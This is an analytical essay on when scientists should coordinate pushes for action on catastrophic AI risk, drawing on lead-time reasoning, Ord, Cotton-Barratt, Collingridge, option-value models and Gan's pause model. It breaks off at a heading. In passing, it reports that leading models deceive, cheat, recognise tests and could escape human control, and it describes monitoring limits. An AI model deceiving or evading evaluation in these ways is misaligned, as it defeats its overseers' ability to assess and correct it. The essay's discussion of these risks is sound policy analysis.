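# When scientists should act together on AI risk: the costs of moving too early and too late

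## What a coordinated push is and how its timing can go wrong

A coordinated push is an organised public effort by many scientists or institutions to get others to act on a risk. The organisers may publish a joint statement, call for a moratorium, or campaign for a body that assesses the evidence. Physicists and biologists made such efforts over nuclear fission and genetic engineering, and AI researchers have made several since 2015. The timing of the next one matters a great deal to scientists who think advanced AI could be catastrophic, because an early push has to rely on thin evidence and may persuade nobody, while a late one may leave no time for the measures they want.

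### The risk, and AI in late 2026

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause or enable harm on the scale of mass death, or a lasting loss of human control over the future. Misuse is one way this could happen. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts.

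Another way is loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only with extreme effort or losses, if at all. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires that the systems can undermine human control, that they tend to use that ability, and that people have deployed them somewhere with enough access to do damage. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

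Recursive self-improvement is relevant to both dangers. It means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, with less and less human work, though some writers use the term only when humans do none of it. If it happens, dangerous capabilities could arrive much sooner than anyone has prepared for.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control. They used evidence published before December 2025, and their judgement is now dated. AI agents carried out several high-profile hacks during 2026. According to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November.

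In the same month, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, reported on how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main figures. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up, as of October 2026, to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants, but METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around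 twelve times as productive. Their estimates come from informal polls and interviews, so they deserve much less weight than the benchmark trend.

### Asks and audiences

The organisers of a push make a request, or ask, and some asks demand much more than others of the people who have to grant them. The least demanding ask is for attention, where the signatories want others to treat the risk as serious, and a minister can grant that with a speech. Research requires money, whether for better tests of dangerous capabilities or for a standing scientific assessment. Building the capacity to act later demands more, because governments must develop expertise and legal powers and companies must give outsiders access, although nobody has to stop anything yet. Immediate restrictions, such as a moratorium on training larger models, impose their full burden at once, whether or not the danger turns out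 to be real.

Most pushes combine several of these. In September 2026, twenty-two researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a joint paper on what they called an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven research squeezes years of progress into months. According to a Korean news article, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), they proposed that companies report how far they have automated their research, that regulators station staff inside the companies, and that there be a way to cut back or suspend development if a company misses safety standards. They also wanted contingency plans for shocks to employment and for conflict between states. Almost all of these measures build capacity, and none would by itself halt a training run on the day a government adopted it.

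Once a warning is public, its organisers no longer control what people take it to be asking for. Responding to a later warning from Meta's head of AI, the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She was someone the scientists were trying to reach, and she wanted immediate restrictions.

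Ansari belongs to one of the three audiences for a push: sceptical colleagues, governments and the public. A sceptic here is an informed person who doubts that catastrophic AI risk is likely, near or worth prioritising. Sceptical colleagues read the underlying papers and want to see results. Officials and journalists turn to them for a second opinion, so they have more influence than their number suggests. Governments can compel companies to do things and can act on much less than proof, but they work to legislative calendars. The public mostly does not follow the technical argument, but it can make a subject hard for politicians to ignore.

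Timing that suits one of these audiences can be wrong for another. Hinton's recent warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, which Common Dreams also reported, may be what a legislator needs to hear, but it gives a fellow scientist who doubts its premise no new reason to accept it.

### Lead time, late error and early error

Lead time is the time between a push and the moment the measures it asks for take effect. It has two parts, since somebody must first adopt a measure and then make it work. Write *p* for the date of the push, *L* for the lead time, and *D* for the last date on which the measure could still prevent the harm. A push is a late error when too little time is left for both steps:

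*p + L > D*

The latest useful date for a push is therefore *D − L*. Because *L* depends on what the scientists ask for, a push can be too late for a new statute but early enough for a reporting scheme.

A push at date *p* is an early error if waiting until some later date would have led to better protection overall. This comparison has to include all the effects of the push, such as which measures governments adopt, how good those measures are, and how readily people listen to the next warning. Scientists may push on weak evidence, persuade few people, and still have chosen the best available date, because *D − L* would have passed before their case improved. A warning about a real danger can also be an early error if it fails and makes people less willing to listen to a better-founded warning a year later. Since nobody can observe what would have happened at another date, scientists have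 to estimate *D* and *L* and guess how much stronger their case will look if they wait.

A push can also come too late for policy even while the evidence is still too weak to support it. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, well before the launch of ChatGPT. The Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British think tank's commentary on the report of the same name. That is more than five years, counting only from the formal proposal. Suppose *D* is September 2028, about when the twenty-two researchers thought AI could have automated most of the complex AI research projects that take people months. A law as slow as the AI Act would have needed its push by the middle of 2023.

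But the evidence was not yet available in 2023. When Bengio launched the second safety report in February 2026, he told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He was referring to early signs that leading models deceive, cheat and recognize when they are being tested. Scientists who asked for such a law at the start of 2024 would have had little of this evidence to show their colleagues, and enforcement would have begun in 2029.

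The date in this example is an assumption, and automated research is not in itself a catastrophe. The AI Act is also unusually broad, and a legislature in a hurry could pass a narrower law faster. Still, Bengio and colleagues list the general mismatch among the main obstacles to governing AI: the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

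Other requests can be met faster. Governments agreed to support an international scientific assessment at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and its first full edition appeared fourteen months later, in January 2025. Under the same assumed deadline, scientists could wait until the summer of 2027 to push for such an assessment, although it would protect nobody until someone acted on it. If Hinton is right that Congress has about a year, the useful requests are those Congress could adopt and put into operation within twelve months, which rules out anything resembling the AI Act.

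Let *E* be the date on which the evidence would persuade most sceptics. If *E* falls before *D − L*, scientists can wait for it and still act in time. If it falls later, as in the example, no date for a push is both well supported and early enough. What scientists ask for can change these dates. Research and compulsory disclosure may bring *E* forward. Having inspectors and legal powers already in place shortens *L* for any restriction that proves necessary later. Slower development, if anyone can secure it, delays *D*. Scientists therefore cannot sensibly choose when to push until they know what they will ask for.

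### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early can entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious damage.

The evidence is limited partly because researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a particular output, and tests before release do not reliably predict how it will behave in use. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence than it used to be. In addition, developers keep to themselves much of what they know about their training data, problems during development and the results of internal tests. Bengio and colleagues add that commercial competition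 and slow institutions make the dilemma worse, and would still cause problems even if the evidence were good.

METR's work at Anthropic is a fair illustration, because its reviewers had far more access than outsiders normally get. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covered, and by then Anthropic had completed at least two more training runs.

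In METR's companion assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though the reviewers noted that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but the redactions still leave sceptical colleagues with little evidence against which to test METR's conclusions.

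The opposite danger is acting too soon, and a good example is rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Such a threshold made sense when developers improved their models mainly by using more computing power in training. They have since found that letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers also improves results. A training threshold can miss that improvement altogether, and a legislature that has written one into law may need years to change it.

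All of this applies to measures rather than warnings. The harm that Bengio and colleagues associate with moving early comes from bad rules that stay in force. A warning puts no rule in force, and its signatories can revise it the following week, though they risk their credibility. Evidence that is too thin to justify a moratorium may therefore still justify a public statement or putting inspectors into companies, and a scientist can sign a statement without endorsing a moratorium. An early warning can still lead to a bad rule if a government responds with a hasty law. But the case for early preparation can be strong even when the case for early restriction is weak. Bengio and colleagues write that managing a possible loss of control could require substantial advance preparation despite the uncertainty.

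Their report recommends no specific policy. The first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), to which an international group of 75 experts contributed, likewise left policymakers to judge how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves. Scientists can push for an assessment of this kind, but the assessment is not itself a push. Bengio has taken part in both, putting his name to the September paper seven months after he launched the 2026 report. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) summarised the paper's warning as being that the world is not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion.

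## Why the same effort is worth more at some times than at others

How much scientists' effort achieves at a given date also depends on what they ask for, because the value of a month spent recruiting colleagues changes over time differently from that of a month spent drafting a statute. The philosopher Toby Ord explained why in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), using AI as his main example of an existential risk, which is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential. He described one factor that makes later work more valuable and four that favour working early.

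### Ord's five factors

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to judge how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that another risk was more serious, that she chose the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Her choice was reasonable given what she knew, but she could have achieved more by working later.

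When scientists push for action together, the difficulty of predicting future technology is most harmful to detailed rules. Their drafters must specify which systems the rules cover and what tests those systems must pass, which means guessing what the technology will look like years ahead. Limits based on training compute show how quickly such guesses can become outdated. A call for attention is less vulnerable because it specifies almost nothing that could turn out to be wrong.

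Course setting is worth more when done early, because the sooner a group corrects a wrong direction, the more it gains. Scientists who want a joint statement should therefore settle whether they need a moratorium or inspection powers before they collect a thousand signatures for either.

Ord's third factor is self-improvement, by which he means lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree or political influence. A scientist who learns how a legislature works, or earns the trust of a few officials, can use that knowledge or trust in every later effort.

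Growth is any work that leads other people to work on the problem, such as recruiting scientists. Ord thought an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of work later, although growth levels off once the most willing people have joined. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse. Organisers of a joint statement face a small version of this problem, because they usually have to ask for less to get more people to sign.

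The last factor, serial depth, applies when each stage must finish before the next can start. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor before the ninth, however many of them there are. Ord was least certain of this factor, partly because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. Public policy probably needs longer. A legislature has to pass a law before a regulator can hire staff under it, and the staff have to learn the work before they can inspect anyone. Much of the lead time described in the last section comes from serial depth, so extra money or signatures do little to shorten it.

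Ord gave rough estimates for two of these effects. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. These are guesses with no data or model behind them, and Ord called for quantitative work. We also can't multiply them to get a hundredfold advantage for recruiting, because he did not say that both start from the same baseline.

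He also allowed for some early specialist research, which can show whether a risk is credible and make a subject respectable enough for mainstream academics to take up. This exception is important when trying to persuade sceptical colleagues, because a few solid results may recruit researchers whom no statement would persuade.

### The advice when only a few years remain

Ord's conclusions relied on having a lot of time. He cited a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among respondents in the "Top 100" of AI researchers, the median was 2050. Ord inferred that most of the risk lay some 25 to 35 years away, and he recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, with specific research taking a larger share afterwards. That decade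 ended in 2024, so even on the original forecast, some effort would by now have moved to specific research under his schedule.

If the danger is only a few years off, the case for recruiting first is much weaker. If recruitment compounds at 20% a year, which is within the double-digit growth Ord thought possible, one hour becomes about 95 over 25 years, close to his figure of a hundred, but only 1.7 over three years. Nearsightedness also matters less, because the dangerous systems would probably resemble those that researchers can already study, so a rule drafted now is less likely to miss them. Serial depth, however, becomes a hard limit. A measure that needs four successive year-long stages cannot be ready in three years, no matter how much anyone spends on it.

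Scientists who expect the danger by 2029 should therefore do nearly the opposite of what Ord advised in 2014. They should bring draft text, name the agency that would carry it out, and prefer measures that existing law already permits. Recruiting is still worthwhile, since a joint statement can gather names in weeks, but only if the new signatories can help almost at once. For scientists who still expect the danger in 2040, recruiting at the same 20% would multiply their effort more than tenfold, and much of the older advice still applies.

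### Cotton-Barratt's case for preparing for an early danger

Scientists do not know which of these situations they are in. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that because of this uncertainty, they should give early scenarios more weight than their probability alone would justify. If the danger comes soon, only those working now can help, whereas if it comes late, many other people will have had years to work on it. The argument assumes that each additional year of work on a problem achieves less than the one before. An extra year of work now would then do more good if the danger comes soon, because less work will have been done in total.

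His first model compares a little extra work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with the same amount aimed at its arrival 20 to 70 years away:

*relative value = relative probability × relative relevance × relative crowding*

Relative probability is how likely the early arrival is compared with the late one. Relative relevance allows for nearsightedness, since people can see more clearly what would help when a danger is close. Relative crowding is the total work the late problem will eventually receive, divided by the total for the early one. The formula includes it because Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work done on it. One more unit of work then adds a benefit proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total work.

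Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so work on the early danger was about three times as valuable as work on the late one. His second model assumes that work attracts further work, so that someone who raises the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on. In that model, the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already had. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much, and 0.22 × 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the late danger about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the true answer to be between the two results. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by orders of magnitude, and that the models gave weak support for more attention to early scenarios.

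Even this conclusion may be too strong. Eight people estimated the first quantity and five estimated each of the others, and they disagreed widely. Multiplying the lowest answers to the three questions in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion.

The assumption of logarithmic returns is also doubtful for a joint push. It is fair to assume diminishing returns in research, where people tend to try the most promising ideas first, but a bill fails whether it has 10% of the votes or 40%. If an early danger leaves a campaign time to reach only 40%, the extra effort produces no law, whereas with another five years it might have passed the bill. Cotton-Barratt's argument is therefore weakest for the most demanding requests. It works better for technical groundwork,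 or for persuading one more company to admit outside testers, where partial success is worth something.

Cotton-Barratt assumed that more people would work on the problem later, and so far he has been right. Ord recalled in 2026 that he did not know what the political scientist Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they met ten years earlier. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. The trend could reverse if years pass without incident and people decide that the warnings were wrong. If the danger then came late, fewer people would be prepared for it than Cotton-Barratt assumed.

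He also suspected that people neglect early scenarios partly because they hate to look silly. Suppose the chance that the danger comes soon really is 1%. In most of the 99 cases in 100 when it doesn't, everyone will think afterwards that the chance was practically zero, and anyone who spent a career preparing will seem to have wasted it. The same prospect can discourage scientists from signing a warning even when signing is right.

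### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Broad Timelines*, where he argues that nobody should plan around a single date, because well-informed people disagree too much about when AI will transform the world. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over if their goals conflicted with ours and that double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. Wiblin (2026) reports in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview published in August, that Ord had kept that median and could not rule out arrival within nine months, though he thought it less likely.

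Forecasters known for expecting AI early also give wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ended after 2050.

Ord thinks policymakers tend to misuse this kind of uncertainty. Some will pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others will wait for the forecasts to converge, which he expects to happen only when the events are about to occur and there is little time for anything but hasty, unthinking responses.

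The last section used a single date, *D*, after which a measure would be useless. With a range of dates, each measure has some chance of being ready in time. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years from planning to having an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if he were sure of having those five years. A law as slow as the EU's AI Act needs slightly longer. On Ord's estimate, one proposed today would have nearly a four in five chance of being in force before transformative AI arrives. With Kokotajlo's median, and treating his threshold as the deadline, the chance is below one half. Such a law looked pointless under an assumed deadline of September 2028, but under both forecasts it has some chance of being in force in time.

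This calculation overstates the value of slow measures, though. A slow law fails when the danger comes soon and little else is ready, and Cotton-Barratt wanted to give those cases more weight. Ord puts the chance of arrival within five years at one in five, which makes it about a quarter as likely as later arrival. That ratio is close to the median of 0.22 that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave when they divided early from late arrival at 20 years. If their other two medians also held for a five-year line, work on the early danger would again be three to four times as valuable, but they estimated those medians for the 20-year line. Ord accepts a milder version of the point. AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

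He would like governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for early arrival, and suspects that specialists in AI risk already do so, perhaps too much. One reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the essay disagreed, arguing that many specialists do research that can be useful only if there is plenty of time, and that too few try to gain more time. Scientists who act jointly can prepare for more than one date. They can use the same statement to ask for incident reporting that starts within months and a law that may take five years.

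### If the danger comes late

People disagree about whether preparing for an early danger is wasted if the danger comes late. Another reader in the Forum discussion, who put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%, argued that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful on longer ones, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful on short ones. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay objected that work aimed at short timelines can do harm, because AI companies, including Anthropic, reason that powerful AI may come soon and that they should be at the frontier to make it safe, and then they advance the frontier. A third participant answered that the companies would build the technology whatever reasons they gave.

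Ord more usefully asks how closely the work depends on present conditions. By 2035 the leading companies, core technologies and public mood about regulation may be different, so anything tailored to the companies and politicians of 2026 could lose most of its value. A trained inspectorate with general powers would remain useful because it could inspect whatever systems exist by then, and better methods for testing models would also keep much of their value. A campaign built around one named year fares worst, since its organisers can lose credibility once the year has passed. Early work on inspection and testing capacity is therefore fairly likely to be useful whenever the danger comes, while early work on detailed restrictions is useful mainly if the danger comes soon.

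### The Collingridge dilemma

Ord's case for leaving specific work until later assumes that later work will still be able to change things. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason to doubt this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His argument, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that people could easily change a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

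A technology becomes harder to control as it spreads because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Firms invest, users reorganise their work around the product, and both then have reasons to resist changes. The lead time *L* from the last section therefore grows. While scientists wait for better evidence, the latest useful date for a push, *D − L*, moves earlier, even if the danger does not arrive any sooner.

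To keep technology controllable, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct if they prove mistaken, and keeping several options open, an idea quantified in the next section. According to Genus and Stirling, he identified long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology will be hard to correct. Large AI data centres have many of these features.

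One objection is that societies have controlled many new technologies rather well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that this experience refutes the strongest form of the dilemma. If a new factory process emits a known pollutant, regulators understand the harm from the start. In civil aviation and nuclear power, operators and regulators did not fully understand how accidents might unfold, so they built layers of precaution into equipment and training. But the article lists AI among the poorly defined technologies that are hardest to manage, because one name covers many different activities and rules may target the wrong ones.

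That classification fits AI as a whole better than it fits the largest models. Only a few technically capable companies build those models, and the same article says a similar concentration made aviation and nuclear power easier to control. Some of the dangers are also familiar. Public health authorities know what a dangerous pathogen does, whether or not AI helped to make it. But loss of control to AI systems is a new kind of harm, and the article finds that newly identified harms bring the longest delays and disputes. In the nuclear industry, almost everyone also accepted that a reactor disaster would be terrible and that operators should prevent one at considerable cost, so people argued mostly about details. Researchers have not reached that kind of agreement about AI.

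## When waiting pays: a decision model with numbers

Collingridge's advice to keep options open resembles the economic concept of option value, which is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Option value can make waiting the better decision even when acting now looks worthwhile. Scientists considering acting together may also gain from waiting, but only if better evidence arrives while they still have time to use it.

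### Option value and irreversible choices

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the decision to develop wild land. The owner can develop the land later but can't restore the wilderness after building on it. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of what people learn by delaying an irreversible commitment.

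In a made-up example, a government can build a dam now, which would be worth $60 million, or next year, when it would be worth $50 million. By next year, biologists will know whether the valley the dam would flood is worth $100 million or nothing, which are equally likely. The valley is worth $50 million on average, so a government that compares building now with never building will build. But if it waits, half the time it will keep a valley worth $100 million, and half the time it will build a dam worth $50 million. Waiting is therefore worth $75 million on average, $15 million more than building now.

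The information alone is worth $25 million, because without it a government that waited would end up with $50 million whatever it did. Delaying the dam costs $10 million. Economists have used "option value" for both the gross value of the information and its value net of the cost of delay, as Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. If building the dam now were worth $80 million, the biologists' findings would still be worth $25 million, but the delay would cost $30 million and the government should build. Scientists who argue for waiting because they will know more in a year therefore also have to show that the knowledge is worth more than the delay costs.

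With pollution, acting and waiting can both be irreversible. Pindyck (2000), in *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy*, gave the example of a rule that makes coal-burning power companies install scrubbers. The companies cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which favours waiting. But if the pollution does permanent damage, the government cannot reverse the harm done while it waited, which favours acting. Saphores and Carr analysed pollutants that build up in the environment and found no simple rule when uncertainty is small, because the two effects work in opposite directions. When uncertainty is large enough, their model favours cutting emissions immediately, so great uncertainty is not always a reason to wait.

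For AI, the sunk costs include what companies spend to comply with a rule, the damage done by a bad rule that stays in force, and the credibility organisers lose if their warning seems to have been wrong. The irreversible harm is the catastrophe, and how it compares with the sunk costs depends on what the organisers ask for.

The dam example also assumes that the biologists will finish their study whatever the government does. Scientists waiting for AI companies to release evidence can't be sure the companies will release it, and may have to push for disclosure first.

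### A model of one early push

The model below is only an illustration, with invented inputs. Here, "danger" means a catastrophe that will happen unless scientists bring about measures that prevent it.

- *p* is the chance that the danger comes soon.
- *q* is the chance that it comes later, if it does not come soon.
- *e* is the chance that a push now prevents the harm, if the danger comes soon.
- *k* is the credibility cost, the amount by which a push now lowers a later push's chance of success.

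Suppose that the measures won by a push now will have lapsed if the danger comes late, so scientists will have to push again. A push now then adds *p × e* to the chance of preventing a catastrophe and takes away *(1 − p) × q × k*. Ignoring what the push itself costs, scientists should push now if

*p / (1 − p) > qk / e*

With *q* = 0.5, *k* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.2, the right side is 0.25, which puts the threshold at *p* = 20%. In 100 equally likely futures at that threshold, the danger comes soon in 20, and pushing now prevents it in 4 of them. The danger comes late in 40, and in 4 of those, pushing now makes a later push fail. The gain and the loss are equal. If *p* is any higher, pushing now is better.

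The threshold is sensitive to both *k* and *e*. If an early push lowers a later one's chance of success by only two percentage points (*k* = 0.02), the threshold falls to about 5%. If *k* stays at 0.1 but sceptics are unmoved and officials follow the sceptics' advice, *e* might be only 0.05, and the threshold rises to 50%. An early push may also make *k* negative, by training people to draft legislation or creating an office that makes the next push easier. It then helps whether the danger comes early or late, so pushing now is better at any value of *p*. The next section covers the evidence on how large *k* is.

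More simply, scientists should push now if the chance of an early danger, divided by the chance of a late one, *(1 − p) × q*, is greater than *k / e*. On Ord's estimate, AI is about a quarter as likely to arrive within five years as later. If it is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, a push now is worthwhile on his numbers as long as *k* is less than a quarter of *e*. For example, a push with a 20% chance of working is worthwhile if it lowers a later push's chance of working by less than five percentage points. That limit is higher if early arrival is more dangerous, as it may well be because people would have had less time to prepare.

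### Adding a sign of danger

So far, scientists who wait have had no second chance if the danger comes soon. Suppose now that a usable sign, such as a serious AI incident, precedes an early danger with probability *w*. A push after the sign succeeds with probability *r*, or *r − k* if scientists have already pushed once. Scientists who wait then have a chance of *wr* of preventing an early danger. Those who push now succeed with probability *e*, and if they fail, they may still succeed after the sign. Pushing now is better if

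*p[e + (1 − e)w(r − k) − wr] > (1 − p)qk*

In this model, the option value of waiting comes entirely from the sign. With *w* = 0.5, *r* = 0.3 and the other inputs at their original values, the bracket falls from 0.2 to 0.13, which raises the threshold from 20% to about 28%. A scientist who puts *p* at 25% should therefore push now if she expects no sign, but wait if she thinks these values of *w* and *r* are about right.

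Writing the bracket as *e(1 − wr) − (1 − e)wk* makes the reasons for the change easier to see. A push now adds nothing in futures where a push after the sign would have worked anyway, and a failed push now makes a push after the sign less likely to succeed.

The table gives the lowest *p* at which pushing now is better, with *q* = 0.5 throughout. The last column follows the same sign convention as before.

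| Chance that a push now works (*e*) | Credibility cost (*k*) | Threshold with no sign | Threshold with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 20% | 28% |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% | none: waiting is always better |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 17% | 23% |
| any | negative | none: pushing is always better | none: pushing is always better |

When *e* is 0.05 and *k* is 0.1, waiting is better even if the danger is certain to come soon. Scientists prevent it 15% of the time if they wait and 14.5% of the time if they push now. That difference is far too small to rely on, but it shows how a weak push can do harm overall if it uses up credibility that scientists will need after an incident.

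With a very good sign, waiting can be better than even a stronger push. If *w* were 0.9 and *r* were 0.8, waiting would be better at every value of *p* even with *e* at 0.2. But *r* has to account for lead time, because a sign that comes six months before the danger is too late for a law that takes longer than that to take effect. A later section considers whether AI will give a usable sign at all.

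### What the model leaves out

Some of the omissions make waiting look better than it is. The model assumes that everything an early push achieves has lapsed by the time a late danger arrives, which is too pessimistic for an inspectorate or a law. Suppose that half of successful early pushes leave behind measures that still work later, and that a later push would otherwise succeed half the time. If we leave out the sign, the original threshold then falls from 20% to about 9%. The model also assumes that the loss of credibility from an early push never fades, and that it occurs even when the push succeeds, although a success might well make people more willing to listen.

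Other omissions bias the model towards pushing. The danger never comes in 40 of the 100 futures above, and the model gives those futures no weight because it assumes a push does no harm. But a moratorium in such a future could deprive people of useful medicines and other benefits for no reason. Losses of this kind can't be recovered, and they are largest for immediate restrictions.

Scientists also have more options than the model includes. They can push several times, ask for little at first and more later, or leave an early push to others. Audiences may respond differently, so a statement could lose the trust of sceptical colleagues while making legislators more attentive. Since *e* depends on what scientists ask for, each request has its own threshold.

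Close to a threshold, the choice between pushing now and waiting makes little difference. With no sign, the original inputs and *p* at 25%, pushing now raises the overall chance of preventing a catastrophe by only 1.25 percentage points, compared with 7.5 points when *p* is 50%. Scientists near a threshold would do better to change what they ask for, so that it is more likely to succeed or damages their credibility less, than to argue about whether *p* is 22% or 28%.

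### Gan's model of when to pause development

Two economic models published in 2026 cover some of these questions in more detail, although they deal with when to develop or launch AI rather than when to warn people. They are useful here because a company deciding when to pause faces a similar choice. It can stop early, when it knows little, or continue until it has stronger models to study but less time left.

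Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled a company that divides its computing power among customers, research into more capable models, and safety research. Each month brings some hazard of losing control of AI permanently. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces the hazard from every later model. Ignoring the growth of computing power, an extra month spent on safety before resuming the same development path lowers the total risk if

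*mA > w*

Here *m* is roughly the fraction by which the safety knowledge gained in the month reduces later hazard. *A* is all the hazard still to come, and *w* (unrelated to the *w* above) is the hazard of running the current model for one more month.

Gan based his numbers on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. They cover the 18 months from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over those months is 75%. In the first month, *m* is about 0.086, *A* is 1.39 and *w* is only 0.002, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. After about month 16, pausing for an extra month does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

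Starting the pause later has two possible advantages. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Under Gan's condition, a later start is better only if the extra protection it gives afterwards is greater than the protection lost in the meantime plus any increase in the hazard of the pause itself. He applied this to a 12-month pause:

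- If safety research stays equally productive and all the knowledge carries over, the company should pause immediately. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.
- If productivity triples over the period, an immediate pause is still best.
- If half of the knowledge is lost along the way, the best start is month 2.1, but the gain from waiting until then is negligible.
- If productivity triples and half of the knowledge is also lost, the best start is month 9.2. The chance of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% after an immediate pause.

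Even in the case that most favours waiting, an immediate pause lowers the risk by about 45 percentage points, and waiting for the best month lowers it by only about 3 more. By analogy, scientists would gain from delaying a push if later evidence made it much more effective and the results of an early push would fade before anyone needed them. This fading is an assumption of the threshold model.

Gan also asked whether a regulator could both keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and delay no stage of development by more than a year, since a longer delay might let a rival catch up. With a ceiling of roughly 5%, no policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as his central estimate. If it is at least 69% as productive, a company can meet them by spending a year entirely on safety and then repeating its usual path, with all its spare computing power still going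 to safety. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator cannot yet know which case applies.

These figures depend on a 75% risk that many experts would reject. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, but he found that lowering the risk and the ceiling together doesn't change the productivity requirements. He also assumes that companies obey the rule and that outsiders can measure the hazard. METR's partly redacted review of Anthropic suggests that regulators are far from being able to measure it.

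### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

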